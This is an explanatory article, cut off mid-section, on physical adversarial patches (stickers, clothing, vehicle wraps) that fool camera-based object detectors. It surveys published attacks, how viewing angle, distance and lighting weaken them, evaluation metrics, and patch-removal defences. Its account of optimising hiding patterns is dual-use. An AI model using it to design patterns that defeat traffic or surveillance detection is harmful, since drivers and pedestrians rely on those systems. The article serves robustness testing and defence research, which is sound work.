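# Testing defences against physical adversarial objects under varied angle, distance and lighting

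## What are physical adversarial objects, and how do they fool a detector?

A physical adversarial object is a real thing, such as a sticker, a shirt or a car's paintwork, with a pattern computed to make a camera-based vision system fail. The system is usually a detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class ("person", "stop sign") and a confidence score. Cars use detectors to find signs and pedestrians, and security systems use them to find people on video. Much of the research concerns the adversarial patch, a printed pattern, computed against a model, that an attacker fixes on or near an object.

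The early demonstrations fooled classifiers, simpler models that give a whole image one label. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) photographed printed pictures with a phone, and a classifier mislabelled about two thirds of the set that survived printing best. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) 3D-printed a turtle that was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign and got its chosen wrong label in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) changed the label for a banana to "toaster" by placing a sticker beside it. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov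 and colleagues, 2018) then extended the attacks to detectors, making a stop sign vanish from a detector's output, and *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) hid people who held a patch of about 40 × 40 cm.

### One image through a detector

The last two papers both attacked YOLO v2, an older member of a widely used family of fast detectors. In the version that Eykholt and colleagues attacked, the network divides the image into 19 × 19 = 361 cells and proposes five candidate boxes in each, which makes 1,805 boxes for every image, regardless of its content. Each box has a position and size, a box confidence (the probability that the box contains any object, also called objectness) and a probability for each of 80 classes. A box's score is its box confidence times its highest class probability. Newer detectors differ mainly in the number of candidates.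 *TrackFlood* (2026) gives 8,400 for recent YOLO models on an image of 640 × 640 pixels, and 300 for RT-DETR, a detector of a different design.

Nearly all of these boxes are useless, and two filters remove them. The first is the confidence threshold, which deletes every box that scores below a set value. The second removes duplicates, since one stop sign typically attracts several overlapping boxes. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes the usual algorithm for this, non-maximum suppression. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose overlap with it exceeds a limit, and repeats the process on the remaining boxes. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by their combined area, with the shared part counted once.

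Most detectors built on convolutional networks still merge boxes this way, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), but YOLO26 and some others learn to output one box per object and can skip the step. A hiding pattern can still work against detectors that skip it, because they still score boxes and apply a confidence threshold.

Now put a stop sign in front of the camera and set the threshold at 0.3. The scores below are invented.

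| Candidate box on the sign | Score, plain sign | Score, sign with pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.08 |

With the plain sign, all three boxes pass the threshold. The merging step keeps A and deletes B and C because they overlap it heavily, so the detector reports one stop sign at 0.80. With the pattern, no box reaches 0.3, so none gets to the merging step and the detector reports no sign. The pattern can suppress a box by lowering only its box confidence. If box A had a box confidence of 0.89 and a stop-sign probability of 0.90, cutting the box confidence to 0.22 would be enough, even with the class probability unchanged.

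But the attacker has to suppress every candidate. If box B had kept a score of 0.31, the detector would still have reported the sign, so Eykholt and colleagues computed their pattern to push down the highest stop-sign probability in any cell or box. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 would let boxes A and B both pass and the sign would reappear, but there would also be more false alarms elsewhere in the image. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection*, found that a badly chosen threshold produces many misses or many false alarms even without an attacker. Testers have not settled on one value. On the same detector, YOLO v2, Eykholt and colleagues discarded boxes below 0.1, while Thys and colleagues judged their patch at 0.4, which makes hiding easier, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

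Thys and colleagues also compared patches designed to lower different detector outputs. They measured recall, the share of people the detector still found, taking its own output on unpatched images as 100%. A patch computed to lower the box confidence cut recall to 26%. One computed to lower only the "person" probability cut it to 78%, and tended to make the detector assign the person to another class. A patch of random noise reduced recall to 87%, presumably because it covered part of the body. Any test of a patch needs such a control, because a blank board would also cause some misses. Later attacks target other parts of the pipeline as well. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a pattern that also shifts the boxes and disrupts the merging.

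### Kinds of object, and the two aims

The objects differ mostly in how much surface the pattern covers. Stickers leave most of the object visible. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a detector by sticking two rectangular bars on a real stop sign. A whole-sign poster is the size of the original sign and covers its entire face. Clothing attacks began with patches on the chest. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, tested printed posters and wearable clothes, and later designs repeat the pattern over the whole garment so that the camera sees it from every side. *PBCAT* (2025) notes that an attacker can print such a texture on cloth and make an outfit from it. A vehicle wrap covers a car in a similar way. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) treats it as a change to the object's full appearance, and notes that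 small patches are strong attacks but tend to be high-contrast and easy for people to notice. Shaped objects, like the 3D-printed turtle, carry the pattern on a curved surface, so the part in view changes as the camera moves.

Any of these can serve one of two aims. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is present, while an appearing attack makes it report one that is not there. (*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses these terms; Eykholt and colleagues call them disappearance and creation attacks.) A hiding attack could make a car drive through a junction, and an appearing attack could make it brake for nothing. A hiding attack must keep every box on an object below the threshold, whereas an appearing attack needs only one box above it. A pattern that makes the detector relabel a stop sign as a different sign combines the two, since the detector misses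 the stop sign and reports a false sign in its place.

### Why a patch and not a faint change

Early adversarial examples changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. Kurakin and colleagues limited the change to 16 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 in their main experiments. To make such changes directly, an attacker has to alter the image after the camera takes it and before the model receives it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) points out that this requires breaking into the camera system. Someone at the roadside can alter only the things that the camera films.

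Printing and photographing a faint change can weaken its effect. Eykholt and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on road signs, list the reasons: the camera may fail to register very small differences, the printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker cannot control the background, which shifts as the car moves. Kurakin and colleagues had measured part of this loss. Their most finely tuned method made the classifier mislabel 99% of the image files. After printing and photographing, the figure fell to 40%, but the classifier also mislabelled 29% of unaltered pictures photographed in the same way, so most of the effect had gone. A cruder method that made larger, coarser changes lost almost none of its effect.

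Brown and colleagues dropped the requirement that an attack be hard to see. Their patch completely replaces one region of the image, using any colours that help the attack, and leaves every other pixel unchanged. They computed it to work on average over many backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations (a technique called expectation over transformation, or EOT), so the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance. Once someone has computed the pattern, anyone with a colour printer can use it. People can see the patch, but this matters less than it might seem because many vision systems run with nobody checking the images.

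### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate how each change to the pattern would affect the scores. For most real products, this probably assumes more knowledge than an attacker would have. Eykholt and colleagues defended the assumption by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's model. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses white-box patches to benchmark defences against the worst case.

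A black-box attacker has no access to the detector's internals. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) distinguishes attackers who query the target and study its outputs from those who compute a pattern on a model they do have and try it on the target. The second method works only if the pattern transfers, meaning that it also fools a model it was not computed on. How well a pattern will transfer is hard to predict. The stop-sign poster that Eykholt and colleagues computed on YOLO v2 in 2018 hid the sign from that detector in 85.6% of frames in the laboratory and 72.5% outdoors. Against Faster R-CNN, which has a quite different architecture, the same poster hid the sign in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors. Thys and colleagues reported that their person-hiding patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. A vendor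 therefore cannot rely on keeping a detector's internals secret to protect it, and a tester who tries only patterns computed on other models may badly underestimate the risk.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their knowledge of the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in use and computes the attack accordingly, for example by choosing a pattern that a patch-finding filter will fail to detect.

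### Counting success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of frames or runs in which the attack achieves its aim, so a lower ASR is better for the defender. A run is one complete pass of a camera towards or past the object. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues count frames, so if the detector misses the stop sign in 150 of a video's 200 frames, the hiding ASR is 75%.

Average precision (AP) scores the detector rather than the attack, and higher is better. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes the calculation. All the boxes for a class are ranked by score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object enough, commonly with an IoU above 0.5, and no higher-scoring box has already been matched to that object. Precision (correct boxes divided by all boxes so far) and recall (correct boxes divided by all real objects) are then calculated at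 each step down the list. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

Take a test set with four real stop signs, on which a detector outputs five boxes:

| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.80 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Each sign found adds a quarter of the precision at that point, and the missed sign adds nothing, so AP is ¼ × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0), or 69%. If a pattern lowers the second box's score from 0.80 to 0.20, the box drops to the bottom of the list. The precisions at the three correct boxes become 1, 2/3 and 3/5, and AP falls to 57%.

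That is a fairly mild drop, given that a system with a threshold of 0.3 misses the sign altogether. The drop is mild because evaluators usually compute AP with a threshold near zero. Zhao, Lv and colleagues, for example, got the best AP from one YOLO model at 0.001. AP can also fall if the attacker adds a phantom sign instead of hiding a real one. Adding a phantom that scores 0.97 to the original list lowers AP to 48% (after the customary smoothing of dips in the curve), although the detector still finds the same three real signs. An AP figure should therefore be reported with a hiding or appearing ASR, measured at the deployed system's threshold.

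Success per frame and success per run can differ widely. If a patch hides the stop sign in 950 of 1,000 frames, split evenly over ten runs, the hiding ASR is 95% per frame. But many commercial cars use spatial memorisation, which means they remember a detected sign until they have passed its position. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which identified this design, concludes that a hiding attack on such a car must succeed at every moment when a detection could trigger the memory. If any one of the 50 failures is enough to trigger it, the hiding ASR per run is zero when five failures fall in each run, but 90% when all 50 fall in the same run. Spatial memorisation helps an appearing attack, because a phantom sign that the detector reports in 5% of frames could succeed in every run if those frames are spread across the runs.

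## Why is it hard to fool a detector across angles, distances and lighting?

A detector processes a camera's image of a printed pattern, and the pixels in that image change whenever the camera moves or the lighting changes. A pattern that hides a sign in one frame may do nothing half a second later. A fixed pattern's operational envelope is the set of viewing conditions under which it works. If a car has spatial memorisation, meaning it remembers signs it has already detected, the envelope of a hiding attack must cover practically the whole approach.

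### Distance

The size of an object in the image follows from a simple formula:

pixels across = focal length in pixels × object width ÷ distance

The focal length in pixels is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the field of view. For an image 640 pixels wide with a 74.5° field of view, that is 320 ÷ tan 37.25°, or about 421 pixels. A stop sign 0.75 m wide then looks like this:

| Distance | Pixels across the sign | Width of sign in one pixel |
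|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 8 | 9.5 cm |
| 20 m | 16 | 4.8 cm |
| 8 m | 39 | 1.9 cm |
| 4 m | 79 | 1.0 cm |

Each pixel averages the light from the part of the sign it covers, so details smaller than that part blend together. Red and green stripes 2 cm wide are distinct at 4 m but merge into a muddy brown at 20 m. A coarse pattern stays distinct at longer range, but its size in pixels still changes with distance, and the network responds to shapes partly by that size. A blob that disturbs the network when it is 3 pixels wide may not do so when it is 15 pixels wide.

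The change is also fast. A car at 50 km/h goes from 20 m to 8 m from a sign in under 0.9 seconds, or about 26 frames at 30 frames per second, and the sign becomes two and a half times as wide and tall in the image.

The resolution that matters is that of the image entering the detector, so a sharp camera's advantage is mostly lost if the system shrinks its picture to 640 pixels before detection. A narrower lens makes the sign cover more pixels. With a 30° field of view, the same sign at 20 m spans 45 pixels instead of 16. Two tests "at 20 m" may therefore not be comparable unless the testers also report the sign's size in pixels.

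### Angle and shape

When a flat surface turns away from the camera, its apparent width shrinks with the cosine of the angle. It keeps 87% of its width at 30°, half at 60° and about a quarter at 75°. The height hardly changes, so the turn squeezes the pattern only horizontally. When the sign is 8 m away and turned by 60°, it covers about 20 × 39 pixels.

In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how viewing angle affects appearing attacks. They generated patches with a text-to-image model, pasted them into street scenes at every degree from −90° to 90°, and recorded a detector's confidence that each patch was a stop sign. For most of the 15 text prompts, confidence peaked near the head-on view and fell as the angle increased to either side.

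Parts of a patch on a curved surface, such as a torso or a car door, face the camera at different angles, and folds in cloth hide strips of the pattern and bend the rest. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *AdvReal*, filmed people in patterned tops and trousers as they turned through a full circle. The hiding ASR was generally highest from the front and back and dropped from the side, where the camera saw less of the pattern and the wearer's face, hands and feet stood out more.

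An attacker who can reach the camera can avoid the problem of changing angles and distances. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera, where it stays in the same position relative to the lens.

### Printing, light and the camera

Even expensive printers shift a pattern's colours. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) printed three patches on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000 and photographed them with three cameras. On a scale of 0 to 255, the largest difference at any pixel between the file and the photograph averaged 221. They also report that 99% of pixels differed, but that count means little, because 78% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanging scene taken 30 seconds apart. A detector therefore gets a slightly different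 image each time, even when nothing moves.

Light changes the pattern in several ways at once. Dim light reduces its contrast, glare covers its colours with white, and a shadow adds an edge the attacker did not design. The camera's automatic exposure also adjusts the brightness of the whole picture, so a sign against a bright sky comes out dark, and a sign in headlights can wash out to near white.

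The camera's processing removes more detail. Noise reduction smooths fine texture, and white balance shifts the colours. Video compression commonly stores colour at half the resolution of brightness, so a sign 16 pixels wide has only eight colour samples across it. Motion blur matters mostly when the camera turns or shakes. If the camera turns at 20° per second during a 1/100-second exposure, the image smears by about 1.5 pixels, or about a tenth of that sign's width.

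Distance and poor light can combine to weaken an attack. Huang and colleagues photographed people in printed clothing at 2, 3 and 4 m, in good and poor light, and ran the pictures through the YOLOv5 detector. For an early design, AdvPatch, the attack success rate for hiding people fell from 81% at 2 m to 27% at 4 m in good light, and from 35% to 11% in poor light. T-SEA, a newer design, stayed above 80% in every condition. The team's own patterns also mostly remained effective, but at 4 m one fell from 97% in good light to 34% in poor light.

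However, their way of counting makes the attacks look more effective than they are. They count an attack as successful whenever the detector's box overlaps the person with an IoU below 0.5, so a badly placed box counts as a miss. In their digital test on YOLOv2, their own pattern's ASR fell from 87% to 45% when a box with an IoU of only 0.1 counted as a detection. They also give no figure for plain clothes in the printed test, so some of the misses in poor light might have happened with plain clothes too.

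### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

In early 2017, nobody had shown that an adversarial pattern could keep fooling a detector throughout a camera's approach. That July, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that existing patterns could not. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs with each of three standard attack methods aimed at a YOLO detector, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. If the sign filled the width of the sheet, these distances are equivalent to viewing a 0.75 m sign from about 1.8 m and 5.4 m.

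At 0.5 m, the detector found 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 m it found 28% and 27%, so the attack had stopped working, although the detector was also missing most of the unaltered prints at that distance. Patterns computed against a sign classifier were coarser, and one of them worked better at the longer distance, cutting detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m. Each pattern worked best at a particular distance, as expected from the pixel arithmetic.

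They then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector ran at two frames per second and rarely misread an altered sign. In one case it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. They argued that a simple majority vote over recent frames would be enough to protect a car.

All three attack methods compute a pattern for a single image, without accounting for changes in view. The experiment showed that such patterns fail from other viewpoints, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. Lu and colleagues partly acknowledged this. They called their attack on the detector less than ideal because it targeted outputs unrelated to the stop sign, and they left open whether someone could build a pattern that works in most viewing conditions.

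Eykholt and colleagues fooled classifiers with stickers on stop signs. They computed the stickers using photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and added artificial changes of brightness and position. The stickers fooled one classifier in most frames filmed from a moving car, and a poster covering the whole sign fooled it in every stationary and drive-by test. Stickers computed for a second classifier succeeded in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of frames from a moving car.

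The sign's appearance varied less for these classifiers than it does for a detector, because the experimenters cropped it out of each frame and resized it before classification, which removes most of the change in scale. In October 2017 the sceptics replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, reporting that the altered signs did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN in their standard configurations. They argued that a detector has to find the sign itself and places its box imprecisely, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. They saw no evidence that any pattern could fool a detector despite this shifting and changes in scale, angle and light.

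Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), members of the same group, provided the evidence in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. Their patterns fooled both detectors, including on physical objects, but only with large alterations. *ShapeShifter* (2018) then fooled Faster R-CNN with stop signs that a person would probably find odd but would still read correctly. When Eykholt and colleagues turned to detectors in 2018, they found that the range of physical changes in their classifier work was too narrow and had to extend it.

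The sceptics were right that a pattern made for one view fails at others, and that success against a classifier does not carry over to a detector. But they underestimated what an attacker could do by designing a pattern for many views and allowing it to be conspicuous.

### Computing a pattern for many views

The usual way to plan for many views is EOT, which Brown and colleagues used for their sticker. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, give a version for vehicle wraps, which in simplified notation is:

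choose p to minimise E[ L( f( R(p, c) ) ) ], with c drawn from C

Here p is the pattern, and c is one set of conditions, such as a distance, an angle and a kind of light. C is the range of conditions the attacker wants to cover. R(p, c) is a simulated picture of the pattern under conditions c, and f is the detector. L is a loss, a number that is low when the attack succeeds. For a hiding attack, it can be the detector's score for the object. E is the average over the conditions.

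A program picks a few conditions at random, makes the pictures and runs the detector on them. It then calculates how each part of the pattern affects the average loss, adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats the process. Lou and colleagues ran 20,000 rounds of eight pictures each.

Attackers usually add penalties to the loss so that the pattern can be printed accurately and still works when captured by a camera. One penalty is the non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues adopted from work on face recognition. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances to all the colours the printer can produce, then adds up these products. A colour that the printer can match exactly contributes zero. If the printer had only two colours, at distances of 0.2 and 0.5 from a colour in the pattern, that colour would contribute 0.1.

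The other common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with values 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 3, while a row with values 0, 0, 1, 1 scores 1. The penalty favours larger, smoother shapes, which are less degraded by distance and blur. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) uses a similar smoothness term. The study also pulls the patch's average brightness towards mid-grey and keeps a minimum of contrast. Its simulated pictures vary in brightness, noise, rotation, scale and perspective. Each penalty rules out some patterns that would have worked better on a screen.

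### What averaging costs

The same pattern has to fool the detector at every angle, at every distance and in all lighting, so improving it for one view can make it worse for another. The invented scores below give the highest box score on a stop sign for a detector with a threshold of 0.3. The pattern was computed without views from 30 m.

| Pattern computed for | 5 m | 10 m | 20 m | Average, 5–20 m | 30 m |
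|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m only | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Lowest average, 5–20 m | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Lowest worst score, 5–20 m | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

The first pattern is by far the strongest at 10 m but fails at the other distances. The second is weaker at 10 m but covers more distances and has the best average, though the detector still finds the sign at 20 m. The third has a slightly worse average but hides the sign at all three distances. None of them works at 30 m.

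Lou and colleagues found gaps like the one at 20 m in real methods. They mapped the camera positions from which three EOT-based vehicle wraps failed, and the failures clustered in similar places for all three. They attribute this to the car's shape and its unpatterned parts, which make some views naturally hard to attack. To address this, they keep a running difficulty score for every combination of conditions and sample the difficult ones more often. In simulation, this lowered the AP, averaged over six detectors, from 9.7% to 6.8%. The map may be more useful to a tester than the sampling method, because a test that uses mostly these hard views will make a detector look safer than it is.

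Ji and colleagues trained adversarial patches at nine horizontal angles between −75° and 75°. Patches whose pixels they computed directly did well at those angles but poorly at others. Their own method, which instead learns an addition to the patch generator's text prompt, generalised better. They also printed patches and photographed them by a road from 15 angles between −70° and 70°. Averaged over these angles and five detectors, the success rate of appearing attacks rose from 28% to 52% for one patch generator and from 23% to 66% for another, compared with zero for a conventional patch.

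Testing a defence at distances the adversarial patterns weren't designed for can make it look better than it is. If the patterns were computed for 5 to 20 m, a good result at 30 m is almost no evidence that the defence works, because the patterns would probably have failed there against an undefended detector too.

### Learning a pattern through a real camera

EOT can prepare a pattern only for the changes that someone has simulated. Biton and colleagues measured how much less effective patches can become when the simulation is incomplete. They computed patches for five objects, including a car and a stop sign, using the default settings of a public attack library. The patches lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 when pasted into the image, but only to 0.90 when printed. A more careful attacker's patches would probably lose less of their effectiveness after printing.

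Their alternative, PAPLA, does not use the simulation. A projector throws a patch onto the object, a camera photographs the scene, and a program adjusts the patch according to the detector's output and projects it again. Each adjustment therefore reflects the effects of the lens, the room light and the camera's processing. In the laboratory, PAPLA reduced YOLOv3's score for a stop sign to zero, while the printed patch left it at 1.00. The score for a toy car fell to 0.16, compared with 0.96 for the printed patch.

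The result depends heavily on the set-up, though. The camera had two lenses, and when the team counted the higher of the two scores, the toy car's score rose from 0.16 to 0.59. Presumably a pattern fitted to one lens works less well with the other. The team also ran the procedure on the toy car under 81 combinations of projector, room light, distance and angle. The median drop in confidence was 45% from straight ahead, but only 11% at −20° and 6% at 20°. With this many runs, the difference was not statistically significant.

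The median drop grew with distance, from under 1% at 0.5 m to 77% at 1.5 m. Beyond 1.5 m the detector missed the toy car even without a patch, so at that distance the patch only had to suppress a detection that was already fragile. The paper also concludes that the method is robust to changes in room light, but it bases this on indoor levels of 100 to 400 lux, while daylight is usually above 10,000 lux.

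In an outdoor trial, PAPLA hid a parked car completely from the detector and lowered a stop sign's score from 0.95 to 0.39, so a system with a threshold of 0.3 would still report the sign. PAPLA needs a stationary object, a clear line of sight and preferably a pale surface. These requirements make it better suited to testing how strong an attack can be at one exact spot than to attacking moving traffic.

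### Relightable models

Earlier attacks on vehicle detectors mostly relied on driving simulators with simplified lighting. Lou and colleagues also used simulation but made it more realistic. Their method, R-PGA, reconstructs the real vehicle from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many small, soft-edged blobs.

In ordinary splatting, the colour of a blob depends on the viewing direction and includes the original lighting. An attack computed on such a model can give the same spot on a door one colour from the left and another from the right, which no sticker can do. R-PGA separates the surface's own colour from its roughness, its metallic sheen and the light falling on it, and lets the attack change only the surface colour. It can then show the same wrap under different lighting, while a second model redraws the background to match.

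The team put stickers with its own pattern and five earlier ones on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. They took about 1,200 pictures per method from all sides, at distances of 20 to 50 cm, and ran them through YOLOv3. The AP for the car was as follows (lower is better for the attacker):

| Pattern on the car | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| DTA | 79% | 80% | 91% |
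| ACTIVE | 35% | 24% | 40% |
| GCAC | 64% | 23% | 82% |
| GRAC | 61% | 45% | 82% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 36% | 22% | 45% |
| R-PGA | 30% | 18% | 36% |

The detector found the unaltered car equally well in all three kinds of light, so the differences in the other rows come from the patterns. The clearest case is GCAC, which in normal light was about as damaging as the best of the earlier methods, with an AP of 23%. In low light the AP was 82%, and the pattern had lost most of its effect. A tester who used only one kind of light could therefore have rated GCAC either a serious threat or almost harmless. Modelling light while computing a pattern does not guarantee success. GRAC's designers did this, and their pattern still failed almost as badly in low light.

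R-PGA did best in every column, but by less than the paper reports. The paper gives a margin of 6.1 percentage points over RAUCA-E2E, which it treats as the best competitor. ACTIVE did better than RAUCA-E2E, with a lower average in the same table, so the margin is really 4.4 points. R-PGA's pattern was also much weaker on the model car than in simulation, where it cut the same detector's AP to 2%.

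Camera distances of 20 to 50 cm correspond to about 5 to 12 m from a full-size car. The camera looked down at angles of 30° and 60°, which at full scale puts it roughly 2.5 to 10 m above the vehicle. That might suit a camera on a pole or a drone, but the test did not include the nearly level view from a following car.

### How varied is "varied"?

Papers often describe a pattern as robust to changes of view after testing a small range of them. The printed and projected tests in this section covered the following conditions:

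| Test | Object | Distance | Angle | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Stop signs on A4 paper | 0.5 and 1.5 m | Not varied systematically | Not varied |
| Biton and colleagues | Toy car, projected patch | 0.5 to 1.5 m | −20° to 20° | 100 to 400 lux |
| Ji and colleagues | Patches on office paper | One distance | −70° to 70° | Not varied |
| Huang and colleagues | Clothing | 2 to 4 m | Full turn, in a separate test | Good and poor |
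| Lou and colleagues | 1:24 model car | 20 to 50 cm | All sides, from 30° and 60° above | Three levels |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | 24 cm patch on a person | 0.5 to 1.5 m | −30° to 30° | Not varied |

The pedestrian study in the last row describes its three distances as typical of near, medium and far observation in surveillance, but few surveillance cameras are within 1.5 m of the people they film. With the 421-pixel focal length from the earlier example, the patch would span 67 pixels at 1.5 m but only 10 at 10 m, where most of its detail would be lost. At 0.5 m, the same camera would capture a strip of the scene 76 cm wide, so the detector would see little more than the person's chest and the patch. The angles are mild too, because a turn of 30° narrows the patch by only 13%.

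The study ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle and reported high success rates for hiding from the detector, with the highest at 1 to 1.5 m. Even 20 successes in 20 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

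## How do defences find and remove an adversarial patch?

Most defences that work on the image mark the pixels they classify as part of a patch, blank or repaint them, and then run the detector on the cleaned image. The detector stays the same, so a vendor can add such a defence to a system already in use. The methods differ mainly in what they measure to tell a patch from the rest of the scene.

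### The mask and its two errors

The marked pixels form a mask, M, which is 1 on the suspected patch and 0 everywhere else:

cleaned image = (1 − M) × image + M × filling

*Segment and Complete* (SAC; Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) removes the patch completely because it can also disturb detections elsewhere in the image, as detectors use objects' surroundings to recognise them. SAC fills the masked area with black. *Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) instead repaints it, working inwards from the edge with weighted averages of the pixels outside. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences and found that simple fillings such as black generally work well enough.

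The mask can miss part of the patch, or it can cover something real. Suppose the patch is 20 × 20 pixels:

| Mask | Share of patch covered | IoU with patch | Real scene erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 20, inside the patch | 75% | 75% | None |
| 20 × 20, exact | 100% | 100% | None |
| 40 × 40, around the patch | 100% | 25% | 1,200 pixels |

Tarchoun and colleagues count a patch as found if the IoU is above 0.5. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, require only that the mask covers at least half of the patch. The 15 × 20 mask passes both tests, although it leaves a quarter of the pattern in the image. The 40 × 40 mask fails the IoU test but passes the coverage test, although it also erases an area of the scene three times the size of the patch. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that very wide masks would score well on their measure, and they report the detector's AP alongside it.

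The harm a wide mask does depends on the attack. In an appearing attack, there is usually nothing important under the patch, so erasing too much does little harm. In a hiding attack, the patch is on the object, and a wide mask can erase both. If the pattern covers the whole object, as a whole-sign poster does, even a perfect mask filled with black hides the object, as the attacker intended.

Wrong erasures also matter when nobody is attacking, because almost every frame a camera takes is free of patches. At 30 frames per second, a defence that erases something real in 1% of frames does so 18 times a minute. In principle, an attacker could also decorate a sign with a busy pattern that would not fool the detector but would make the defence erase the sign.

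### Sharp changes in brightness: LGS

Early patches looked like coloured noise, with abrupt changes from one pixel to the next. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, used this as their cue. Their method, LGS, calculates the gradient at each pixel, meaning how steeply brightness changes there, from the horizontal and vertical changes:

gradient = √(horizontal change² + vertical change²)

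Local gradients smoothing rescales the gradients so that the smallest in the image is 0 and the largest is 1. It then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels and keeps only the gradients in blocks whose average is above 0.1. Finally, it multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, where g is the pixel's kept gradient and λ sets the strength. With λ = 2.3, a pixel of brightness 200 and gradient 0.3 drops to 62, and any pixel with a kept gradient above about 0.43 turns black. Despite the method's name, this step darkens the sharpest details rather than blurring them.

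Ordinary objects also have sharp edges, so LGS reduces accuracy on unpatched images too. At λ = 2.3, it lowered a classifier's accuracy on these images from 75.6% to 71.1%. A gentler setting of 1.5 lowered it only to 72.7% but protected less well against patches. With the largest noise patch, accuracy was 55.7% at λ = 1.5 and 69.4% at λ = 2.3.

The following effects of viewing conditions on LGS are inferred from the formulas, not measured. With the 421-pixel focal length used in the earlier examples, a 24 cm patch is 10 pixels wide at 10 m, so it fills at most 44% of a block. If the average gradient is 0.2 on the patch and 0.01 around it, the block averages 0.094 and LGS does not darken the patch. At closer range, where the patch fills the block, the average is 0.2 and LGS darkens it. An oblique view also makes the patch fill less of each block, and blur lowers the gradients directly.

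Dimming the whole image evenly doesn't affect Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), because LGS rescales the gradients afterwards. But in low light, a headlight or street lamp in view creates a very steep edge, which sets a new maximum for the rescaling and lowers the patch's rescaled gradients. Sensor noise instead adds gradients everywhere, including on real objects.

### Local entropy: Jedi

Jedi measures how varied the pixel values in a small window are, using Shannon entropy:

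H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of the window's pixels that have shade i. If all the pixels have the same shade, H is 0. With 256 possible shades, H can reach 8 bits. Each window below has only 16 pixels, and the shades are invented.

| Window | Shades | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wall | One shade | 0 bits |
| Patch, close up | Eight shades, two pixels each | 3 bits |
| Same patch, further away | One shade on eight pixels, two shades on four each | 1.5 bits |
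| Plain wall with sensor noise | Four shades, four pixels each | 2 bits |

For the patch close up, each shade has a share of 1/8 and contributes 1/8 × 3 bits, which makes 3 bits in all.

Jedi slides its window across the image to make a heat map, then keeps only the places above a threshold:

threshold = mean entropy of clean images + (a + b) × their standard deviation

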